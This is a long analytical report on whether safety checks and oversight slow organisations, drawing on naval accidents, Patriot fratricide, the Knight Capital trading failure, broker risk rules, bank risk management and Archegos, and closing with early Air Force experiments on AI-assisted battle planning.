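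Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes. From then until 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect. Only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, a rate of one every six years, and the later period begins just after a disaster, when an improvement was likely anyway. But even at the post-war rate, the Navy could have expected six or seven losses in those 40 years. Chance alone would rarely reduce that to one, though better designs and a smaller fleet may have helped.

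In 1985 the Navy set up a separate safety and quality office to strengthen compliance with the rules, and its audits revealed discrepancies. A senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that they had started to treat mandatory requirements as goals.

SUBSAFE adds almost nothing to the time a captain needs for a decision at sea, but it can keep a boat in port. USS Boise came home from its last deployment in 2015, missed its overhaul because the shipyards were full, and lost its certification to dive by 2017. It then stayed out of service for years. The check reduced output in this case because the Navy had too few yards to do the required work. Skipping that work would have returned the boat to sea sooner, with an unknown risk of another loss like that of USS Thresher.

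Accidents cause delays of their own. After Thresher sank, the Navy restricted the depth of all its submarines until it understood more. NASA stopped flying the space shuttle for just over two years after each of its two disasters. Naval Sea Systems Command has used this comparison when explaining SUBSAFE.

### Fitzgerald and McCain

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Both ships were based in Japan, where the Navy kept them permanently ready to deploy.

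In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017) explained to senators how the Navy still kept about 100 ships deployed with a fleet 17 per cent smaller than in 1998. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26 per cent of their time training, while those based in Japan had no scheduled training time. Their crews trained when they could between other tasks, and some sailors across the fleet worked more than 100 hours a week.

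Navy crews are certified as competent in particular kinds of work, including seamanship. Among cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan, the share of these certifications that had expired rose from 7 per cent in January 2015 to 37 per cent in June 2017. By then, more than two thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and McCain six of its ten. The Navy objected to these findings.

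The Navy therefore had rules but let ships sail without meeting them. In 2015, GAO had warned about the missing training time. The Pentagon agreed and announced new schedules, but two years later the Pacific Fleet was still reviewing them for the ships in Japan.

Investigators later identified errors that were more immediate than the expired certifications. Fitzgerald's officer of the deck did not call the captain as other ships came close. McCain's crew split control of steering and speed between two consoles and mistakenly believed that they had lost steering, and the ship hit a tanker about three minutes later. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the McCain collision on poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. That finding supports a link with the lapsed certifications, but many ships with expired certificates had no collisions.

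The collisions kept Fitzgerald from sea for about two and a half years and McCain for a little over two. At the planned rate of deployment for ships in Japan, 67 per cent, the Navy lost roughly three ship-years of deployed time. If it had moved 10 per cent of each ship's schedule from deployment to training, the 11 cruisers and destroyers there would have lost 1.1 ship-years of deployed time every year. The training would therefore have saved more deployed time than it used only if it prevented a pair of collisions like these about every three years, and such collisions were much rarer than that.

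An admiral who counted only ships on patrol could therefore defend the schedule. The case for training depends on the 17 deaths, the repair bills, and how well an untrained crew would fight. The calculation also omits the worldwide pause in operations that the Navy ordered after the collisions.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

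Fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes was chasing Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard (ADST, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655*, 2014). The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian aircraft shared with Iranian fighters, and was climbing on its way to Dubai.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the timing from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, heard of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than one minute to make the final choice. He was also fighting the boats, and one of his two guns had jammed.

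| | What the ship's data showed | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Height | Climbing | Descending rapidly |
| Route | Three or four miles from the centre of an air corridor 20 miles wide | Turning into an attack position |

The fighter code appeared once. An operator had left his equipment pointing at the airport instead of following the aircraft, so he may have picked up the code from a military plane on the ground. After that, most of the team believed they were watching an F-14, and one sailor kept reporting that the aircraft was descending while his own screen showed it climbing. Medical experts called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misread evidence that conflicts with what they expect.

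Rogers had permission to engage the aircraft at 20 miles but held off because he had detected no radar signal typical of a fighter. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so waiting until it was within about ten miles gave his team nearly two more minutes. The reports became worse during that time because nobody checked them.

The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the aircraft's height in a few seconds on the display in front of him, but he did not look. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he trusted. Rogers had moved him to that seat from his usual post and given the post to a less experienced officer, which removed a second check on the reports.

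The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the mistaken report of a descent affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway at an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him and ignoring warnings. Both considered his decision reasonable given what he knew.

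The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. That crew had an easier task because it was not in a gunfight, but its identification shows that there was enough time to judge correctly. Crowe's view still has some merit, because acting on doubt about the aircraft would have put Rogers's own ship at some risk.

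### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine succeeded against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army's research laboratory. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with missiles, but crew training did not cover this. The units had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

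The Tornado's crew were flying home when the Patriot battery's screen showed their aircraft as an incoming missile. An electronic query that should have identified it as friendly got no reply. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry later concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been fatal if the aircraft had really been a missile.

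The F/A-18 case involved even less human judgement. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered launchers to be ready for an apparent ballistic missile, but the system was set to fire automatically and did so as soon as the launchers were ready. No public account gives a reliable figure in seconds for the officer's decision, which may not have been a decision to fire at all.

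The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in which they were used. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so friendly flights outnumbered targets by more than 4,000 to one. Even a tiny error rate per flight could therefore produce several mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more control.

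But the board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of those nine missiles caused damage or death. If every launch had needed another approval, one might have got through. A narrower remedy would be to require a second check only when the evidence conflicts, for instance when a supposed missile appears on a route that friendly aircraft use. That requires links between batteries and other radars, which the board found badly lacking.

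Training also mattered. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Operators without that skill cannot provide much oversight, even if they have the authority and time to intervene.

### Perrow, Sagan and the replies

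The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could prevent such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident whatever their managers do. These are systems whose parts can interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene.

Perrow argued that extra safeguards can make matters worse because each adds new interactions. He also thought an organisation could not both leave people on the spot free to improvise, as unexpected interactions require, and impose strict central rules, as tight coupling requires. The carriers seem to be a counterexample, since their crews switched between hierarchy and local authority during a single day.

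Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that appeared to favour the optimists, because no US weapon had ever exploded by accident, but he found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

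Sagan also thought organisations learn less than high-reliability theory implies, because people conceal errors to protect their careers and units. A ship with no recorded accidents may therefore be safe, or its crew may not be reporting them. The flight deck's promise not to punish anyone for calling an unnecessary halt partly addresses this problem, but officers still depend on their superiors for promotion.

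Todd La Porte, one of the three who had studied the carriers, replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible. They wanted to know how certain organisations had avoided them for so long, which is compatible with Perrow's prediction that a failure will eventually come. The reply is fair, but it makes the dispute hard to settle, because fifty safe years followed by one accident would fit both Perrow's prediction and the expectation that accidents will be very rare.

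Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both camps. They argued, among other things, that reliability and safety are different properties, because a system can do harm even when every component works as designed. When the Vincennes shot down the airliner, for example, its radar and computers had recorded the aircraft accurately, and its missiles hit what the captain aimed at.

Rochlin and colleagues also chose organisations that already had a reputation for success, so they could not tell whether failing organisations used the same methods. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the early studies examined only parts of larger organisations. Flight operations are one of a carrier's many tasks, and excellence there need not extend to the rest of the ship. USS Enterprise, one of the two ships Rochlin and colleagues followed, ran onto a rock off San Diego in 1985. They suggest that a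 difficult exercise combining two normally separate ones may have contributed. Karlene Roberts thought the bridge, where rules were more formal, would have benefited from the flight deck's rule that anybody can call a halt.

### What changes with an enemy

Most of this evidence comes from accidents in which no opponent could exploit a delay. The carrier and SUBSAFE evidence therefore shows that demanding checks can coexist with heavy or sustained work, but not how a similar force would fare against a rival that skipped them. The Stark, Vincennes and Patriot cases come closer to showing this, because the crews faced real or suspected attackers. People died on Stark because the crew held fire, and in the other cases because the crews fired.

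Rochlin and colleagues accepted that a navy has to take risks in wartime that it would refuse in peace. In 1945, US naval aviation had 13,201 serious accidents outside combat, which destroyed 6,497 aircraft and killed 3,171 aircrew, yet the United States won the war. American factories had built about 96,000 military aircraft the year before, and the Navy was training pilots in enormous numbers. If it had insisted on the standards of the 1990s, it would have had fewer crashes but probably far fewer pilots.

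A modern navy cannot replace its losses at that rate. An attack submarine takes years to build, so losing one to a bad pipe joint could reduce the force for an entire war. But in a short war, an admiral might reasonably send a submarine to sea with an overdue inspection, because one in the shipyard would also miss the fighting.

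## Trading controls and bank risk management

On a stock exchange, a rival can nearly always take advantage of a delay. Two firms often want the same shares at the same moment, and the exchange gives them to the firm whose order arrives first, sometimes by a few microseconds (millionths of a second). If oversight makes organisations lose, trading firms should suffer more than most. Unlike armies, these firms also know exactly when each order left and how much money it made.

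### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software mistake cost it more than $450 million. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The mistake was in SMARS, a program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, SMARS received one "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to several exchanges until it had bought all 1,000.

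SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept buying after the parent order was complete if anyone had used it.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July and it opened on 1 August, so firms had four weeks to prepare. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, the exchange hoped to win back business from Knight and its competitors. That gave Knight a good reason to be ready on the first day, but the SEC did not blame haste.

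Knight's new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old code was gone from every server. SMARS ran on eight servers, and the technician who installed the update missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

Starting at 8:01 on the morning of the launch, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

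When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused flag, started Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. (The SEC's press release gives four million as the number of orders, but its formal findings use that figure for completed trades and put the number of orders only at "millions".) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

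Senior staff soon saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded that limit. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

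Most of the checks that could have prevented or limited the loss would not have slowed customers' orders. The delays in this table are estimates.

| Missing check | When it could have helped | Delay to each customer order |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician compares the eight servers | Days before | None |
| Somebody reads the error emails | Up to 89 minutes before trading | None |
| The system compares orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | First seconds of trading | Probably microseconds |
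| An automatic stop enforces the account limit | First seconds of trading | Probably microseconds |
| A written rule says when to disconnect | First minutes of trading | None |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped almost immediately. Disconnecting SMARS after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million at the average rate. The actual loss might have differed, because losses did not build up evenly and Knight still had to sell what it had bought.

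A check by a second technician would have been an even better bargain. Suppose it cost $100 in wages and always caught a missed server. It would pay for itself even if only one update in a million would otherwise lead to a disaster of this size.

### Why there are two figures for the loss

Knight announced a loss of about $440 million the next day (The Global Treasurer, *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). In October, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the total to $461.1 million, with $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" matches the later total. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* also describes $440 million as an estimate that the October figure replaced.

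The firm had to raise $400 million from investors within a week and merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year.

### Controls that existed on paper

Knight got into trouble even though it was regulated. SEC Rule 15c3-5 required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and stop trading beyond preset financial limits. Most of the rule had applied to Knight's share trading for more than a year, and all of it for eight months.

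Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out important trading desks, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to judge a control or only confirm that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed that this was not what the rule asked him to certify.

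Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether similar errors could occur in other systems. It had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, so its engineers knew how to build them.

Knight paid a $12 million fine to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. A blog post, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, argues that the two worst mistakes were leaving Power Peg in place in 2003 and failing to test it in 2005, both before the rule existed. It also objects that a program called only by other programs does not normally repeat their checks, just as software does not ask for a password at every step.

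The first point is reasonable, since a rule about market access could not have prevented those mistakes at the time. The second is weaker, because the error happened inside SMARS, after the earlier checks had worked properly. Only a check on what SMARS sent out could have caught it.

### When every broker had to check

Knight's loss shows what can happen without a working check, but not how much a check slows trading. The introduction of Rule 15c3-5 is better evidence of that. The SEC's *risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) applied the rule to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them.

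Some brokers had been letting fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called "naked access". Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, compared it to lending your car to a friend without a licence, as quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013).

Customers liked naked access because it saved time. Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* put the average delay at 450 microseconds for the network connection, 85 for the exchange's gateway and about 125 for typical risk checks. On those figures, skipping the checks cut the total delay by nearly a fifth, from 660 microseconds to 535.

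Most of the rule took effect on 14 July 2011. The SEC (2011) postponed until 30 November the requirement that brokers add up each customer's orders and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, to give them time to build and test the controls. The later date is useful to researchers because brokers had to start these checks separately from the others.

In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared trading in 120 US stocks before and after that date, using data from October 2011 to January 2012. The stocks were divided equally among large, medium and small companies. The comparison allowed for differences between stocks, the general trend, and daily changes in price, volatility and turnover.

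The question was whether slower orders made markets better or worse for other investors. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $10.01, and then news raises its value to $10.05. The dealer hurries to withdraw the offer, while fast traders hurry to accept it. If a fast trader accepts first, the dealer loses four cents. Dealers protect themselves by charging everyone a slightly wider spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. If the new checks slow the fast traders more than the dealer, the dealer loses less often and can narrow the spread.

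That is roughly what happened. The figures below come from the *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*, with the changes in quotes and trades converted from logarithms.

| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
|---|---|
| Number of quotes | Down about 24% |
| Number of trades | Down about 15% |
| Trades that hit a new quote after about 200 microseconds | Down 2.1 percentage points as a share of trades |
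| Trades that hit a new quote after more than 900 microseconds | Up 2.5 percentage points as a share of trades |
| Effective spread, a measure of trading cost | Down 0.004 percentage points, from an average of about 0.067% of the share price |
| Realised spread, roughly what dealers keep | No significant change |

The effective spread fell by about 6 per cent, which is 40 cents off a spread of about $6.70 on $10,000 of shares. This is small for one investor but adds up over the billions of shares traded each day. Because dealers' own earnings per trade hardly changed, Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that competition had led dealers to pass the whole saving on to investors. Some strategies that depended on speed left the market.

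Every broker had to comply on the same day, so no US stocks were exempt to serve as a comparison group. Markets were also calming down after a turbulent summer, which alone would tend to reduce spreads. To address these problems, the researchers looked for similar changes around the same date a year later and when the rest of the rule took effect in July 2011, and found none. They also matched 80 of the smaller US companies with 80 Canadian ones that did not trade in the United States, and liquidity improved more in the US group.

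These tests make it likely that the checks helped, though they cannot rule out the effect of some other change to US markets in the same weeks. Themis Trading, a broker critical of high-frequency trading, describes a working paper that found a larger fall in effective spreads, of 9.6 per cent. The paper studied the same event, so it adds little independent support.

### If only one side has to check

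The rule helped the market partly because nobody could gain an advantage by ignoring it. Suppose two firms skip the checks, and one reaches the exchange in 527 microseconds and the other in 535. If both have to add a check that takes 125 microseconds, the first still arrives eight microseconds ahead. If only the first has to add it, that firm arrives 117 microseconds after the second.

The study therefore gives no reason to think that a firm would benefit from being the only one required to carry out slow checks. If anything, it suggests that such a firm would be worse off, because users of the strategies that disappeared had depended on a speed advantage, and some could not make money without it.

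Adam Afshar, who ran an investment firm that traded by computer, warned that the burden would fall unequally, with broker-dealers able to trade faster than their customers (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*). Both would have checks, but customers would depend on their brokers to carry them out. Afshar had a commercial interest in the issue, and neither he nor the study of the 120 stocks measured the two groups' speeds separately.

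The stock exchange IEX also delays competitors together. It sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which slows them by 350 microseconds and stops fast traders from taking advantage of prices that IEX has not yet updated. When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, it brought in stocks in alphabetical order. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) used this staggered start to compare stocks that had begun trading there with those that had not, and found that trading costs fell on average.

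IEX chose to be slower than the other exchanges and has survived, which shows that an organisation can make being slower part of what it sells. But it has usually had only a few per cent of US trading, so its survival does not show that most customers want to give up speed.

### What winning a race is worth

The private value of speed is easiest to see in races to trade at an outdated price. Everyone has access to the same public information, and whoever reacts first gets the profit. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) calls this profit "latency arbitrage" and describes the competition for it as a socially wasteful arms race.

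Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records from about two months in 2015. Ordinary trading data include only the winner's trade, but these records also included the losers' failed attempts, so the researchers could tell when several firms had raced for the same price.

Shares in the 100 largest companies each had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only around £2, or about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). If the same pattern held in share markets worldwide, races would be worth roughly $5 billion a year.

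A 125-microsecond check would take more than ten times as long as a typical race. If only one firm had to make this check, it would lose almost every close race, however accurate its decisions. The claim that oversight makes firms lose contests is correct here, provided their rivals skip the check.

Vendors now advertise specialised chips that check an order against simple limits in less than a microsecond. A delay that short could still decide an extremely close race to trade, but it would decide far fewer races than a longer one would. A firm can also set its limits in advance, so the chip only has to compare two numbers when an order arrives.

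One serious failure can cancel years of profits from speed. At £2 a race, a firm that won every race in London's 100 largest stocks would make about £100,000 a day and would need around 11 years to earn what Knight lost in 45 minutes. The US market is much larger, so a similar firm there could recover sooner, but it would have to share the profits with other fast firms. A trading firm is therefore in both kinds of contest at once, because each race is a first-mover contest but the firm's survival depends on its total gains and losses.

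The Rule 15c3-5 evidence also shows that speed can benefit a firm while harming the market. A regulator can solve that problem by slowing all firms down together. Armies cannot expect an enemy to follow the same rule unless both sides agree to it and can verify compliance.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

Banks holding large investments usually have days or months to respond to a new danger. For them, speed mostly means adaptation speed, the ability to notice that an investment has become risky and sell it, or insure against a loss, before other banks try to do the same.

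In March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of financial regulators from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, published a comparison of 11 large banks and securities firms. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* examined why some had lost far more than others when the American mortgage market began to collapse in 2007.

At the firms that did better, traders, risk managers and senior executives shared information with one another. Some of these firms recognised the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their exposure while that was still fairly cheap. They also valued their mortgage investments themselves. A firm could, for example, sell a small part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay. Several of the firms that did badly relied on credit ratings instead.

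The supervisors thought that some firms' hierarchies filtered information on its way up, so it reached senior managers late or distorted. The hierarchy in the ELICIT experiment lost time in a similar way. The banks' delays came from how they reported risks internally, and in many cases independent risk managers improved that information.

The report did not name the firms behind its examples, but Goldman Sachs is a well-known case. *Risk Mismanagement*, Joe Nocera's 2009 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, describes how Goldman's finance chief called a meeting in December 2006, after the bank's mortgage business had lost money for ten days in a row. Managers at the meeting decided to reduce the risk. Goldman could react because it valued its positions every day and people outside the trading desk took the results seriously. A bank that valued the same investments once a quarter, or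 trusted their ratings, might not have noticed the losses for months.

This is good evidence that a control can speed up an organisation in one way while slowing it in another. Checking every valuation takes time each day, and traders may resent having to justify their figures, but managers learn sooner that they need to change course.

Cautious banks also gave up profits while the market was rising. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. He was arguing that a bank that held back would lose out to less constrained rivals, and until that summer he had a point. A bank that left the mortgage market in 2005 would have lost fees and perhaps staff to its competitors for two years. But Citigroup needed $45 billion from the US government in 2008, so the comparison between cautious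 and less cautious banks depends heavily on the period measured.

The supervisors compared only 11 firms. They already knew which had done badly when they looked for explanations, and weak controls are easy to find at a firm that has just lost billions. They also wrote before the worst of the crisis, so a bank may have looked well run in early 2008 only because the crisis had not yet reached its most dangerous investments.

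### Measuring the strength of risk controls

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli avoided some of these problems in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by using a larger sample and measuring banks' controls before the crisis. They studied 72 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010.

One index measured how much power each bank gave its risk managers. It took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. Suppose one bank's chief risk officer is a senior executive who earns nearly as much as the chief executive, while another's ranks below the head of trading. The first bank would score higher, on the reasoning that its officer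 could more easily stop a profitable but dangerous trade.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst days. They also had higher profits and better returns for shareholders. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower extreme risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

The last result suggests that powerful risk managers do not always make a bank uncompetitive, since on average banks did not have to give up profits to have them. But the study period includes the worst banking crisis in decades, when avoiding losses was unusually valuable. A study that ended in 2006, before the crisis, might have found a less favourable result.

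The index also measures authority rather than how well people use it. A highly paid risk officer may still approve bad trades, and a less senior one may have the chief executive's complete trust. Ellul and Yerramilli did not time any decisions, so they provide much better evidence about reliability than about speed.

### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 bears more directly on speed, because several banks faced the same failing client on the same day. Archegos, which managed the fortune of the New York investor Bill Hwang, used swaps to make enormous bets on a few companies. In each swap, a bank bought the shares, Archegos received any gain and paid any loss, and the bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. Archegos had such swaps with several banks, and none of them knew its total position.

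In the last week of March, the share price of ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's biggest bets, fell by more than half. On the evening of Thursday 25 March, Archegos told its banks that it had about $120 billion of positions and no more than $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse suggested that the banks coordinate their sales to avoid driving prices down, but they reached no agreement. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold close to $20 billion of shares on the Friday. Credit Suisse took much longer, and had sold 97 per cent of its position by 22 April.

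Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion and Nomura, a Japanese bank, nearly $3 billion. Morgan Stanley lost $911 million, and Goldman said its loss was immaterial.

Banks that sold their shares early had an advantage, since each large sale reduced the price the next bank would get. Credit Suisse's plan might have saved the banks money as a group if all of them had followed it, but each bank could do better by selling while the others waited. Taking the weekend to study the position would have been a costly mistake.

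All these banks were heavily regulated, however, so escaping oversight does not explain why the faster ones did better. The amount of margin each bank had collected also affected its loss, and Morgan Stanley lost nearly a billion dollars despite selling early. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of Credit Suisse's loss came from the Friday itself and how much came from letting the position become so dangerous beforehand.

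Credit Suisse's earlier slowness is easier to explain. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report in July 2021. In 2019 Credit Suisse had accepted margin of only 7.5 per cent on Archegos's swaps. If Archegos stopped paying, a 7.5 per cent fall in the shares would use up the whole deposit. During 2020 the bank's potential loss on Archegos rose to more than ten times its limit of $20 million. Risk staff recorded the breach, but managers let it continue.

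In February 2021 Credit Suisse proposed new terms that would have required Archegos to deposit about $1.3 billion more. Archegos's staff repeatedly put off discussing them, and the bank kept waiting, although its contract let it raise the margin at a few days' notice. A committee responsible for overseeing risky clients discussed Archegos in early March but did not insist on the new terms. The bank also allowed Archegos to add to its positions that month.

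The extra deposit would have reduced the loss by up to $1.3 billion, leaving more than $4 billion. A stricter decision in 2020, when the position was smaller, could have saved much more. Credit Suisse was earning less than $20 million a year from Archegos, so the loss equalled at least 275 years of revenue from that client. That is far more than enough to justify some delay to prevent the error.

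The bank's systems had identified the danger, and people in both the business and the risk department had the information they needed, so the investigators did not blame a lack of controls. Like Knight, Credit Suisse exceeded an existing limit, but its staff had months to respond, while Knight's had minutes. More meetings would have helped only if someone at them had been willing to upset a client.

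### Controls or good management?

These cases do not prove that strong controls made banks quicker. Careful executives may be the reason a well-run bank both has capable risk managers and sells bad investments early. Another bank that copied its organisation chart might not get the same results.

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found some support for this explanation in *This Time Is the Same* (2012). Banks whose shares did badly in the financial crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008 and were more likely to fail. Some trait of these banks, such as their culture or the kind of business they preferred, lasted for a decade. Weak risk managers could be a result of that trait as easily as a cause.

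Ellul and Yerramilli partly answered the objection by comparing each bank with itself in different years. A bank's permanent culture cannot explain why it took less risk after its index score rose. But a new chief executive might strengthen the risk department and sell dangerous investments at the same time, in which case the index's estimated effect would include the effect of the sales.

Tobias Berg came closer to isolating the effect of a control in *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015). He studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. A loan officer could approve an application alone if its credit score met a threshold, but also needed a risk manager's approval if the score fell below it. Applicants just above and just below the threshold were almost the same, and so were the bank's management, culture and business. Requiring the risk manager's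 approval cut the default rate by more than half.

This is strong evidence that a check itself can make decisions more reliable, at least for mortgages near the threshold in one bank. It does not show that the check made the bank faster. A borrower in a hurry might go to a competitor rather than wait for the second approval, but the bank limited that risk by sending only the weaker applications for review.

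The banking evidence suggests that controls help banks respond faster mainly when they give managers information that would otherwise arrive too late, as Goldman's daily valuations did. Goldman's managers still had to act on the figures, and Credit Suisse's managers waited despite having good ones.

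## Experiments on AI-assisted planning and work

Banks' records cannot fully separate the effect of a control from the effect of good managers, because nobody assigned strong controls to some banks and weak ones to others. Experiments can separate such effects better, because a researcher can give people the same kind of task with and without an AI tool, time them and count their mistakes. The US Air Force has done this with battle planning since 2025, and other researchers have tested how well people check a machine's advice. Software companies provide far more evidence about approvals and speed, though little of it is experimental.

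### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers get up to two weeks in Las Vegas to build AI tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. The battle managers then work through a simulated conflict, and the Air Force compares their results with and without the tools.

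In the first experiment, in April 2025, the tools suggested actions, from striking a target to rescuing or resupplying someone, within limits such as the rules of engagement. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that they took on average a seventh of the time to make decisions with the tools, and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about as many errors. Because the tools always came second, practice may explain some of the gain.

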